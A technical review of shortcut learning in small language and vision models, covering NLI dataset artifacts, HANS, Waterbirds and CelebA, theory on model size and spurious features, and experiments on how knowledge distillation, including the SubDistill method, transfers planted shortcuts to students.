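# Shortcut learning in small task-specific language and vision models, and what distillation does to it

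## Dataset shortcuts, small task models and distillation

A machine-learning model can get the right answers on its training data for the wrong reasons, which researchers call shortcut learning. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another may label "the lawyer visited the doctors" as following from "the doctors visited the lawyer" because the two sentences contain the same words. An image model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds may rely on the water or trees behind the bird, in which case it will label a gull in front of a bamboo forest a landbird. Both models can do well on ordinary test data, where a sentence that reuses another's words usually follows from it and gulls usually have water behind them.

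The link between bird and background is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between an input feature and the label that is not part of the task and may not hold elsewhere. If it comes from how people collected or wrote the dataset, it is also a dataset artifact. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model builds on such a link, and it fails where the link is absent. For example, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, cite medical models that detected collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them. Those models did poorly on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

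Shortcut learning matters to anyone who deploys small models, because a small model trained for one task might rely on shortcuts more than a large general one does. Distillation, the usual way of improving a small model, trains it to imitate a large one, which might reduce or increase that reliance.

### Natural language inference and its artifacts

Much of the evidence on language comes from natural language inference (NLI). The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. The usual training set is MultiNLI (MNLI), introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). It holds 433,000 sentence pairs in ten genres of American English, from phone calls to travel guides.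 The premises come from existing text. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect.

That procedure kept the three classes equal in size, but it produced wording patterns that hint at the label. Negating a true sentence is a quick way to write a false one. In one MNLI pair, a speaker on the phone recalls that someone else noticed something funny, and the worker's false version reads "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all." Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction, while "because" tends to mark neutral hypotheses and vague words such as "some" mark entailed ones. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, so it could not have been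 doing inference. It still correctly labeled 53.9% of MNLI's matched test set, which is drawn from the same genres as the training data, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label. The examples it got wrong became a "hard" subset that later studies use as a test. More recently, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" still occurs only with contradiction in the data it examines.

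Word overlap is the other well-known artifact. Workers in a hurry can produce a true sentence by deleting words from the premise, which rewards the lexical-overlap heuristic, the rule that one sentence follows from another if they share words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The heuristic is right for 2,158 of them and wrong for 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first. That leaves 128 pairs, in a training set of 392,702, that contradict the heuristic and can't be handled by the negation shortcut.

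As Gururangan and colleagues point out, the problem is the skewed mix of examples. It can exist even if all of these pairs are labelled correctly. An ordinary test set cannot reveal it because its examples have the same skew.

### How HANS works

McCoy and colleagues built a separate test set, HANS, to test for the lexical-overlap heuristic and two narrower versions of it. One is that a premise entails any unbroken run of its own words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly entail "The actor danced". The other is that a premise entails any complete grammatical part of itself, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly entail "The artist slept". For each of the three heuristics, the researchers wrote five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They filled each template 1,000 times, for a total of 30,000 examples.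 They chose nouns and verbs that stay plausible when subject and object trade places. To rule out unfamiliar grammar as an explanation for failures, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in the relevant constructions.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. Random guessing therefore scores 50% overall. A model that always follows the heuristic also scores 50%, because it gets every entailment example right and every non-entailment example wrong. Accuracy on the non-entailment half separates the two. These examples are the conflicting cases, where the shortcut points to the wrong label, so pure shortcut use scores 0% on them and random guessing scores 50%. Crowdworkers scored 77% on the non-entailment half and 75% on the entailment half, so word overlap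 probably didn't cause their mistakes.

HANS scores also vary widely between fine-tuning runs of the same model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same model 100 times. Every run scored about 84% on MNLI, but accuracy on examples that swap subject and object, like the one with the doctors and the lawyer, ranged from 0% to 66%. A difference in HANS scores between two models is therefore weak evidence if each was fine-tuned only once.

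### Waterbirds, CelebA and the worst group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, an image dataset in which they controlled the spurious correlation. They used it to study debiasing, which means any training method meant to make a model ignore a shortcut. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and about 95% of landbirds appear on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both.

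CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and nobody planted anything in it. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious feature is gender: about 24% of the women in the training set are blond, against 2% of the men. In both datasets, researchers form groups by crossing the label with the spurious feature. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
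|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group. Sagawa and colleagues weight average accuracy on Waterbirds by group size in the training data, so a model that used only the background would average 95% but have a worst-group accuracy of zero. The spurious gap, 95 points in this example, is accuracy on ordinary test data minus accuracy on the worst group or, for a test like HANS, on the conflicting cases. These measures also apply to text. Sagawa and colleagues split MNLI into six groups by label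 and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, and the smallest group is entailment with negation.

A small gap means little unless accuracy is decent, because a model that guesses at random has no gap. MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so subtracting one score from the other mixes different chance levels. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men. If a model gets about half of them right, the standard error of that figure is nearly four percentage points, large enough to obscure many reported differences between methods. Researchers still use both datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests on them and on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

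### Small task models

A task model is a small model trained or fine-tuned to do one task. Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text or images. Many of the language models in this literature are versions of BERT, a text model from Google. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Parameter count is a rough guide to a model's capacity, meaning how complex a function it can learn.

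Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) released 24 sizes of BERT, down to 4.4 million parameters, in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) calls the smallest one TinyBERT. It runs about 65 times as fast as BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) introduces a model with 66 million parameters and reports that it is 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its performance on language-understanding benchmarks. For images, *MobileNetV4* (2024) describes a network that classifies a picture in 3.8 milliseconds on a Pixel 8 phone and gets 87% right on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition.

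Small task models are appealing mostly because of those numbers. A large general model, like the ones behind chatbots, can do many of the same tasks from a written instruction, but it usually needs a data center. A phone has limited memory and battery, and a company that sorts millions of messages a day pays for the computation on each one.

What counts as "small" depends on the comparison, though. Many compression studies use BERT-base as the large model, but it is tiny compared with a current chatbot. If a 66-million-parameter model is less robust than a 110-million-parameter one, that is only indirect evidence about how either would compare with a general model perhaps a thousand times their size.

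### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to match the outputs or internal activity of a larger one, the teacher. The inputs used for this are called the transfer set, which can be the original training data or unlabeled examples. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form. It builds on the observation that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong classes contain information. Given a photo of a BMW, a good image model assigns very little probability to "garbage truck", but still far more than to "carrot". An ordinary label omits this information, so the student trains on soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities over all classes.

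A classifier first computes a score for each class, the logit zᵢ. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Higher values spread the probability over more classes. Suppose an NLI teacher gives a sentence pair the logits 8, 4 and 0:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logit | 8 | 4 | 0 |
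| Soft label at T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Soft label at T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

At T = 1 the soft label is almost the same as a plain "entailment" label. At T = 4 the student can also learn that neutral was a fairly strong second choice. But temperature never changes the ranking. If the teacher predicted entailment because the sentences share words, and the correct answer was neutral, a higher temperature still passes on the mistake, just with a lower probability on entailment.

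The student's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, usually has two parts. In the form that *On effects of Knowledge Distillation on Transfer Learning* (2022) describes, with the temperature correction from Hinton and colleagues, it is

L = α · T² · KL(p ‖ q) + (1 − α) · CE(y, q₁)

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. The KL divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The second part is the cross-entropy on the true label y, which is minus the logarithm of the student's probability for the correct class at T = 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the true labels than on the teacher's probabilities.

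The factor T² compensates for softening, which shrinks the gradient from the first part of the loss. At high temperatures, that gradient with respect to each student logit is roughly the difference between the student's logit and the teacher's, divided by N·T², where N is the number of classes. Without the correction, raising T from 1 to 4 would reduce the teacher's influence by a factor of up to about 16. Turc and colleagues saw no notable gain from tuning the temperature and kept T at 1.

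Soft labels can also convey information about things that the transfer set does not contain. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from a transfer set of handwritten digits. After they adjusted one number in the student, its bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It seems reasonable to worry that a teacher's shortcuts could pass to the student in the same way.

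### Two comparisons

The same digit experiments show how easy it is to misjudge distillation. The large teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when it trained on the labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft labels. Compared with its teacher, the student is slightly worse. Compared with the undistilled baseline, a model of the student's size trained on the same data without a teacher, it makes about half as many errors. In terms of errors:

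student − teacher = (baseline − teacher) + (student − baseline)

7 = 79 − 72

The first bracket is the damage done by using a smaller network and plainer training, and the second is the effect of distillation. Distillation undid most of that damage, but someone who knew only the total of 7 might conclude that it did a little damage of its own.

For shortcuts, the spurious gap replaces the error count as the measure. Comparing the student with its teacher shows whether replacing the large model with the small one reduces robustness, but not why. A student with a wider gap than its teacher may have too little capacity, and distillation may have made no difference or even helped. Separating the effect of distillation from that of capacity requires comparing the student with an undistilled baseline.

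A fair baseline is hard to arrange. In the digit experiment, the small network was trained without regularization (measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely), so regularization alone might have removed some of those 72 errors. Extra data causes a similar problem. Turc and colleagues gave their NLI students a transfer set of 1.3 million examples, while MNLI supplied about 390,000 labeled ones. Such a student differs from its baseline in the text it has seen as well as in having a teacher.

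DistilBERT raises a further difficulty because it is distilled during general pre-training, before it is fine-tuned for a task. The right baseline is therefore a model of the same size pre-trained without a teacher. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) included such a baseline, a six-layer model with 66 million parameters, pre-trained from scratch. They also tested the first six layers of BERT-base, fine-tuned without distillation. This second model has no teacher in the usual sense, but it inherits half of BERT-base's layers and possibly some of its shortcuts.

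## What theory predicts about model size and copied shortcuts

In theory, a larger model may rely less on a shortcut because it is better at recognizing the real feature. But it may also rely more on the shortcut because it has room to memorize the training examples that contradict it.

### A worked example

Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and every input contains two cues, a shortcut and a real feature. The shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time. The real feature always determines the label, but a small model detects it correctly 80% of the time and a large one 99%. These detection errors are independent of the shortcut's errors, and each model combines the two cues optimally.

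The best way to combine the cues is to add their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), which count in favor of the label it points to. When the cues disagree, the one with the higher log-odds decides the answer.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the real feature | 1.39 | 4.60 |
| Log-odds of the shortcut | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Cue that decides a disagreement | Shortcut | Real feature |
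| Average accuracy | 95% | 99% |
| Accuracy on conflicting cases | 0% | 99% |

In about 23 of 100 examples, the shortcut disagrees with the small model's reading of the real feature. The shortcut is right in 19 of those and the reading in only 4, so following the shortcut is the best policy on this data. But a model that does so misclassifies every example where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Average accuracy hardly shows this problem, since the two models are only four points apart.

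Size matters here only because the large model reads the real feature correctly more than 95% of the time and the small model does not. A model that read it correctly 94% of the time would still follow the shortcut whenever the two disagreed. If the shortcut agreed with the label 99.5% of the time instead of 95%, the large model would follow it too.

When a shortcut correlates perfectly with the label, its log-odds are infinite and increasing the model's capacity doesn't help. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) describes a fake-news dataset close to this limit, in which the publisher reveals the label. A pretrained transformer beat a simple linear model on ordinary test data. But when the publisher was no longer predictive, the transformer lost 2.5 times as much average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks articles) as the linear model. No publisher in the dataset had both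 true and false articles, so no training objective could separate a rule based on the publisher from one based on whether the article was true.

### Easy features and slow learning

The example assumes that models weigh cues by reliability alone. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by comparing trained networks with the statistically optimal classifier. They varied each feature's availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it from the input. In one setting, the real feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and this bias grew with depth. Linear models showed little of it. Adding capacity through depth can therefore make a model rely more on a shortcut, even when the shortcut is the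 less reliable predictor.

The order in which a network learns features also matters. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network where the real feature is whether two inputs differ and the shortcut is a single input. It proves that the network learns the shortcut first. If examples where the two features conflict are rare enough, the shortcut then suppresses the real feature, even when there is enough data to learn the real feature without the shortcut present. The proof covers a wide range of network widths, so adding neurons within that range does not solve the problem.

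The real feature does better when conflicting cases make up a fixed share λ of the data. In a simplified version with one neuron, the shortcut's contribution to the score levels off at ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 5% that is 2.94, the shortcut's log-odds in the example. The real feature then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ) and eventually overtakes the shortcut. Cutting the conflicting cases from 5% to 0.1% makes this growth about 20 times slower.

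Models still seem to need a minimum capacity to escape a shortcut. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), one-layer models trained on data that strongly favored a shortcut never scored above 20% on cases that conflicted with it, even after 15,000 passes through the data. Two-layer models could escape the shortcut.

### Why larger models can do worse

The main argument against large models comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained models of many sizes while upweighting minority groups, so that each group counted equally in the loss. Larger models had lower average error, but their worst-group error rose:

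| Worst-group test error | Best small model | Models large enough to fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulated data | 28.5% | About 55% |

Their explanation is that training favors solutions that require less memorization. In the worked example, 1,000 training examples include 50 exceptions to the shortcut and 200 exceptions to a real feature that the model reads with 80% accuracy. A small model can't memorize either set, so upweighting the 50 conflicting cases raises the training loss from relying on the shortcut. A large model can reach zero training error with either feature, but the shortcut leaves it fewer exceptions to memorize. Upweighting then loses its effect because the model already fits the upweighted examples.

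Sagawa and colleagues make this precise for a linear classifier with many inputs of pure noise, which it can use to memorize individual examples. Training finds the solution with the smallest weights that fits the training data. The squared size of the weights need only grow with the number of minority examples if the classifier uses the shortcut, but it grows with the size of the whole training set if the classifier uses the real feature. They prove that the worst-group error is at least two thirds with enough noise inputs, but can stay below one quarter without any. The proof assumes an extreme imbalance, with at most one minority example in about 2,000.

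Increasing model size does harm only if the majority groups are much larger than the minority groups and the shortcut is less noisy than the real feature. In the simulations, larger models did better once the groups were balanced, and small models lost their advantage when the shortcut was noisy enough. Replacing the shortcut with noise eliminated the harm from size.

The two arguments differ mainly in what they assume extra size provides. If a large model reads the real feature correctly 99% of the time, it has to memorize only 10 exceptions when it uses that feature, compared with 50 when it uses the shortcut. The memorization argument then predicts that the model will prefer the real feature. In the simulations, however, the noise in the real feature was part of the data, and the Waterbirds models were classifiers on top of a frozen image network. Extra size in those tests probably did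 more to help the models memorize than to help them read the real feature. The CelebA result is harder to explain this way, because the whole network grew.

The small models' advantage also depends on upweighting, which requires group labels. With ordinary training, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds regardless of model size. Pham and colleagues found that increasing model size under ordinary training does not hurt worst-group performance and may improve it. For large models, discarding majority examples works better than upweighting. A large network trained on only 3.4% of the CelebA training set, balanced across groups, had a worst-group error of 15.1%, well below that of the best small model in the table.

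Fitting every training example may be more of a problem than model size. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove that even in very simple settings, classifiers that fit every training example cannot satisfy certain invariance conditions meant to rule out reliance on spurious features. An algorithm that leaves some training errors can satisfy those conditions in the same settings. A large worst-group error isn't always evidence of a shortcut, though. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) shows that large models can widen differences between groups even if the groups are balanced and the data contain no spurious correlation.

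### Regularization and simple features

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyze ordinary training, without upweighting. They measure reliance on a shortcut by replacing the real feature. For example, a boat photographed against a blue background could be replaced with an unrelated object while the background stays the same. If the model's output still correlates with the original label, the model is using the background.

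In linear regression with more examples than inputs and no regularization, this reliance is zero on average. With a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, reliance on the shortcut rises as the penalty grows, then falls once the penalty is strong enough to shrink all of the model's outputs. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data and a suitably standardized real feature, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Tuning a model on ordinary test data therefore tends to select one that uses the shortcut.

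The analysis also defines "simple" in the common claim that models learn simple features first. A spurious feature is simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as with backgrounds that are mostly one color. A ridge penalty shrinks such features less than features whose variation is spread across many directions. When the researchers spread the background's variation more evenly in photographs of boats and trucks, reliance on the background fell.

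To study size, they use a network with a fixed random first layer, in which training adjusts only the second. When it has far more parameters than training examples, it behaves like linear regression with an effective penalty of

λ_eff = (D/μ₁²) · (μ̃²/n + λ/p)

D is the number of inputs, n the number of training examples, p the number of parameters and λ the actual penalty. The constants μ₁ and μ̃ describe how linear and how nonlinear the network's units are. The effective penalty is positive even when λ is zero, so a large network trained without regularization can still learn the shortcut. Because p appears only in the denominator of the λ term, making an already very large network larger has no effect when λ is zero. This is a much weaker claim than that shortcut use keeps growing with size.

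These results are consistent with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that strong regularization didn't help with ordinary training but improved the worst-group error of large models when the conflicting cases were upweighted. Regularization keeps the model from memorizing those cases, so upweighting them still has an effect.

### What soft labels can teach the student

The large model from the worked example can now teach the small one. When its cues agree, their log-odds add up to 7.5, and it gives the right label a probability of 0.9995. When they disagree, the difference is 1.7, and the label that the real feature points to gets 0.84. The lower probability gives the student evidence that part of the input points to the other label. The two log-odds are even enough to calculate the teacher's weights. Half the sum of 7.5 and 1.7 is 4.6, the weight on the real feature, and half the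 difference is 2.9, the weight on the shortcut.

The student gets this warning only if the transfer set contains examples where the shortcut and the real feature disagree. If the shortcut is always correct in the transfer set, and we ignore the teacher's occasional misreadings, the teacher's output is always 7.5. The student can match it either by giving the real feature a weight of 4.6 and the shortcut 2.9, or by giving the shortcut all 7.5. Both versions of the student match the teacher perfectly on the transfer set, but they give opposite answers when the cues disagree.

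Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, prove a related result for linear models. If the transfer set has at least as many examples as the input has dimensions, and the examples vary in every direction, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly. With fewer examples, it learns only the part of those weights in the directions the data cover. When two cues always agree, the data cover only one direction for the pair, however many examples there are.

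In the worked example, if both cues are equally strong in the input, a linear student that starts from zero splits the 7.5 evenly, giving each cue about 3.8. When the cues disagree, it assigns each label a probability of 50%. If the shortcut's signal is three times as strong, the student gives the shortcut 6.8 and the real feature 0.8. When the cues disagree, it then assigns less than 1% to the label that its teacher would choose. The teacher's soft labels are the same in both cases, so what the student copies depends on the availability of the features. Nonlinear students can fail just as badly. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026), simple distillation methods fell to nearly random accuracy when the training images contained a planted shortcut.

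Adding conflicts to the transfer set removes the ambiguity, but it doesn't by itself make the student better at reading the real feature. Suppose the student still misreads that feature 20% of the time, independently of the teacher. When the student's own cues disagree, the teacher's soft labels give an average probability of about 0.15 to the label the student reads from the real feature. An undistilled baseline would learn 0.17 from the true labels. Both values are below one half, so both models follow the shortcut. The student is far less robust than its teacher, but distillation did not make it less robust than the baseline. Distillation would improve robustness only if it got the student to read the real feature correctly more than 95% of the time.

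Real students often fail to match their teachers even where the data leave no ambiguity. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained an image network to imitate another with the same architecture. The two agreed on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Extra transfer data improved agreement on test images only slightly, so Stanton and colleagues see optimization as a bigger obstacle than the choice of data. Their experiments don't settle the matter for shortcuts, because they measured agreement on ordinary test images, where different answers on the few images in which a shortcut conflicts with the intended feature would barely change the agreement rate.

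Research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from outputs unrelated to it, also complicates the argument. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that this can happen even between models that differ in initialization, training data, size or architecture. A teacher's outputs might likewise contain traces of its shortcuts that the two-cue example leaves out. For example, if the teacher's confidence dips slightly whenever the background is blurred, a student could in principle learn that the teacher uses the background, even from a transfer set without conflicts between the cues.

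### Weak teachers and strong students

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) presents a related theory in which the usual sizes are reversed and a strong student learns from a weak teacher's labels. Researchers use this setup to explore how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher trains on data in which a fraction η_ℓ of examples belongs to the minority group, then labels a transfer set in which that fraction is η_u.

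If the two fractions are equal and the transfer set is large enough, the student always outperforms the teacher. If they differ, it may do worse even with unlimited teacher-labeled data. When the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, the student's improvement is proportional to

g + s · [(η_t − η_ℓ)² − (η_u − η_ℓ)²]

g is the number of group-related features that the teacher mixes up with the real feature, s is how far apart the groups are, and η_t is the minority fraction in the test data. For η_ℓ = 0.4, η_u = 0.1 and η_t = 0.5, the bracketed term equals −0.08, so the student does worse than its teacher when s exceeds 12.5g.

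Experiments on four image datasets, including Waterbirds, fit this pattern. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, the student's advantage over the teacher grew as the transfer set became more balanced. Balancing the transfer set reduced that advantage when the teacher had trained on the original skewed data, probably because such a teacher mislabels many conflicting cases, so adding more of them gives the student more wrong answers to learn from.

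The theory only partly applies to ordinary distillation. It assumes the student separates the real feature from the group better than the teacher does, and a small student of a large model probably doesn't. It also describes improvement over the teacher, so it doesn't predict how the student would compare with a baseline trained without distillation.

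## Experiments with planted shortcuts

In theory, a student can match its teacher perfectly on the transfer set and still rely on a shortcut that the teacher ignores. To test whether real students do this, researchers plant a shortcut in the data. They make a feature unrelated to the task, such as a digit in the corner of a photograph, agree with the label in a chosen share of the training examples. At test time they break the link, and the drop in accuracy measures how much the model relies on the feature. The method also works for text. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues planted a cue in NLI examples.

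The link between the feature and the label can be broken by randomizing the feature. With five equally common labels, a random feature matches the correct label a fifth of the time, so a model that uses only the feature scores 20%, the same as guessing. Another method is the flip test, which compares accuracy on the same examples with the feature set first to the right value and then to a wrong one. The difference is zero for a model that ignores the feature and 100 points for a model that uses nothing else. This difference is a cleaner version of the spurious gap because only the feature changes. In HANS and Waterbirds, the conflicting cases are different sentences or photographs from the ordinary ones, so they could be harder for other reasons.

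### Digits on photographs of birds

*Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* uses the randomized version. The task is to tell apart five kinds of wading bird: spoonbills, flamingos, cranes, limpkins and bustards. In the training photos, the researchers pasted a handwritten digit in a corner, covering one sixteenth of the image. Every spoonbill got a 0, every flamingo a 1, and so on. In the test photos, they chose the digits at random. They ran the experiment with digits on none, half or all of the photos.

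The teachers were standard ImageNet models that had never trained on these digits. ResNet18, a common image network, taught a narrower version of itself. WideResNet101, which is much larger, taught MobileNetV4, the phone model. The third pair consisted of two transformers, ViT-B/16 as the teacher and the small EfficientFormerV2 as the student. In the simplest method, output matching, the student learns only from the teacher's soft labels. The other four also match the teacher's internal activity. Test accuracy, averaged over three runs, was as follows (in percent):

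| Teacher → student | Photos with digits | Teacher | Output matching | Attention transfer | VID | VKD | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 → narrow ResNet18 | 0 | 98.0 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 93.6 |
| | 50 | 97.6 | 83.9 | 86.9 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 91.7 |
| | 100 | 97.2 | 45.6 | 52.0 | 61.6 | 57.2 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet101 → MobileNetV4 | 0 | 98.4 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 96.8 |
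| | 50 | 98.0 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 75.1 | 92.7 |
| | 100 | 98.4 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 → EfficientFormerV2 | 0 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| | 50 | 99.6 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 92.1 |
| | 100 | 99.6 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 58.3 |

The students must have learned the shortcut from the transfer set, because the digits barely affected the teachers. With a random digit on every test photo, the transformer student trained to match its teacher's outputs scored 24.0%, close to the 20% expected from guessing or from reading the digit alone. The random digit matches the bird in a fifth of the photos. If the student got all of those right, it got only 5% of the others right. The same calculation gives 32% for the ResNet18 student and 48% for the transformer student trained with SubDistill.

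At 50% contamination, half of the training photos had no digit, and the rest always had the correct one. The test set had the same mix of clean and contaminated photos. A student that got 90% of the clean photos right and followed the digit on the others would score 55%. The MobileNetV4 student trained to match its teacher's outputs scored 62.7%, so it seems to have learned to recognize the birds but mostly used the digit when there was one.

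The study reports no baseline student trained only on the true labels. Such a student might have done just as badly, because the digit reveals both the true label and the teacher's answer. The results therefore show that these students are much less robust than their teachers, but not that distillation is the cause. They still allow a fair comparison between distillation methods, since each pair uses the same student architecture throughout.

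### How SubDistill works

The methods other than output matching are all layer-wise. They pair up layers of the two networks, four pairs in this study, and add a penalty for each pair to the output loss:

L = KL(p ‖ q) + Σₗ λₗ · ‖a_S − a_T‖²

Here a_S and a_T are the activations of the student and teacher, the numbers that a layer computes for a given input, and λₗ is the weight on layer pair l. The two layers usually differ in size, so an adapter, often a learned linear map, converts one layer's activations to the size of the other's. The methods differ in what they match. Attention transfer compares maps of where in the image each layer is active. VID (variational information distillation) trains the student so that its activations are as informative as possible about the teacher's, and VKD uses adapters that preserve the distances between activations.

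*Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi et al., 2026) introduced SubDistill, a distillation method for students that need only a few of their teacher's classes. It first looks for the part of each teacher layer that matters for those classes. For every training image, it computes the teacher's margin, which is the log of the ratio between its highest and second-highest class probabilities. The gradient of the margin with respect to a layer's activations measures how strongly each activation affects the decision.

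SubDistill then selects K directions in the teacher's layer, where K is the width of the student's layer. They form the columns of a matrix U that maximizes

E[⟨a, c⟩] + (1/β) · E[⟨a, a⟩] + β · E[⟨c, c⟩]

Here, a is the teacher's activations minus their average, c is the gradient, and each product uses only the parts of the two vectors that lie along the chosen directions. The first term is the contribution to the margin. The other two stabilize the solution by favoring directions in which the activations or the gradients are large. With β close to zero, the method becomes principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not those directions matter for the task.

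The student can now train to match this part of the teacher. At each layer pair, the penalty is

E‖V(a_S − μ_S) − Uᵀ(a_T − μ_T)‖²

where μ_S and μ_T are average activations. V is a learned square matrix, restricted so that it can rotate or reflect the student's activations but can't stretch or discard any of them. Finally, SubDistill divides each penalty by the average squared size of its target. This keeps layers with large activations from dominating, and a single weight is then enough for all four pairs.

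Part of the method's robustness may come from the extra targets. A digit that always agrees with the bird predicts the teacher's answer, but it is little help in predicting how the teacher's earlier layers respond to the bird's pose or beak. The restriction on V may help too. An ordinary linear adapter could filter out a digit that the student encodes in its activations, whereas with V, anything that varies in the student's layer but not in the matched part of the teacher's adds to the loss. The restriction can't be the whole explanation, because VKD's adapters have a similar one, and VKD did hardly better than output matching for the two mobile students when every photo had a digit.

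Chormai and colleagues removed SubDistill's components one at a time, using clean images. When they trained MobileNetV4 to classify trucks, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 83.6% if they didn't subtract the student's average activations, and to 84.5% if they didn't rescale the penalties. Using PCA to choose the directions made almost no difference (88.9%). Much of the benefit on clean data thus seems to come from making the training problem easier. SubDistill also needs fewer examples. Trained on 25% of the data, its MobileNetV4 student classified 91.2% of wading birds correctly, compared with 77.1% for output matching. A student that needs fewer examples may learn to recognize the birds before it depends on the digits, but the researchers didn't repeat these ablations with planted digits.

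An occlusion test confirms that the students used the digits. The researchers divided each photo into a 4 × 4 grid and altered one square at a time. They replaced the digit with a different one, and filled any other square with a uniform average color. The relevance of a square p is

R_p = f(x) − f(x without p)

which is how much the student's output drops when the square changes. After training with digits on every photo, the students that used output matching or VID depended mainly on the corner with the digit, while the SubDistill student depended mainly on the bird. Across the test photos, SubDistill was the only one of the three whose relevance scores correlated positively with the teacher's.

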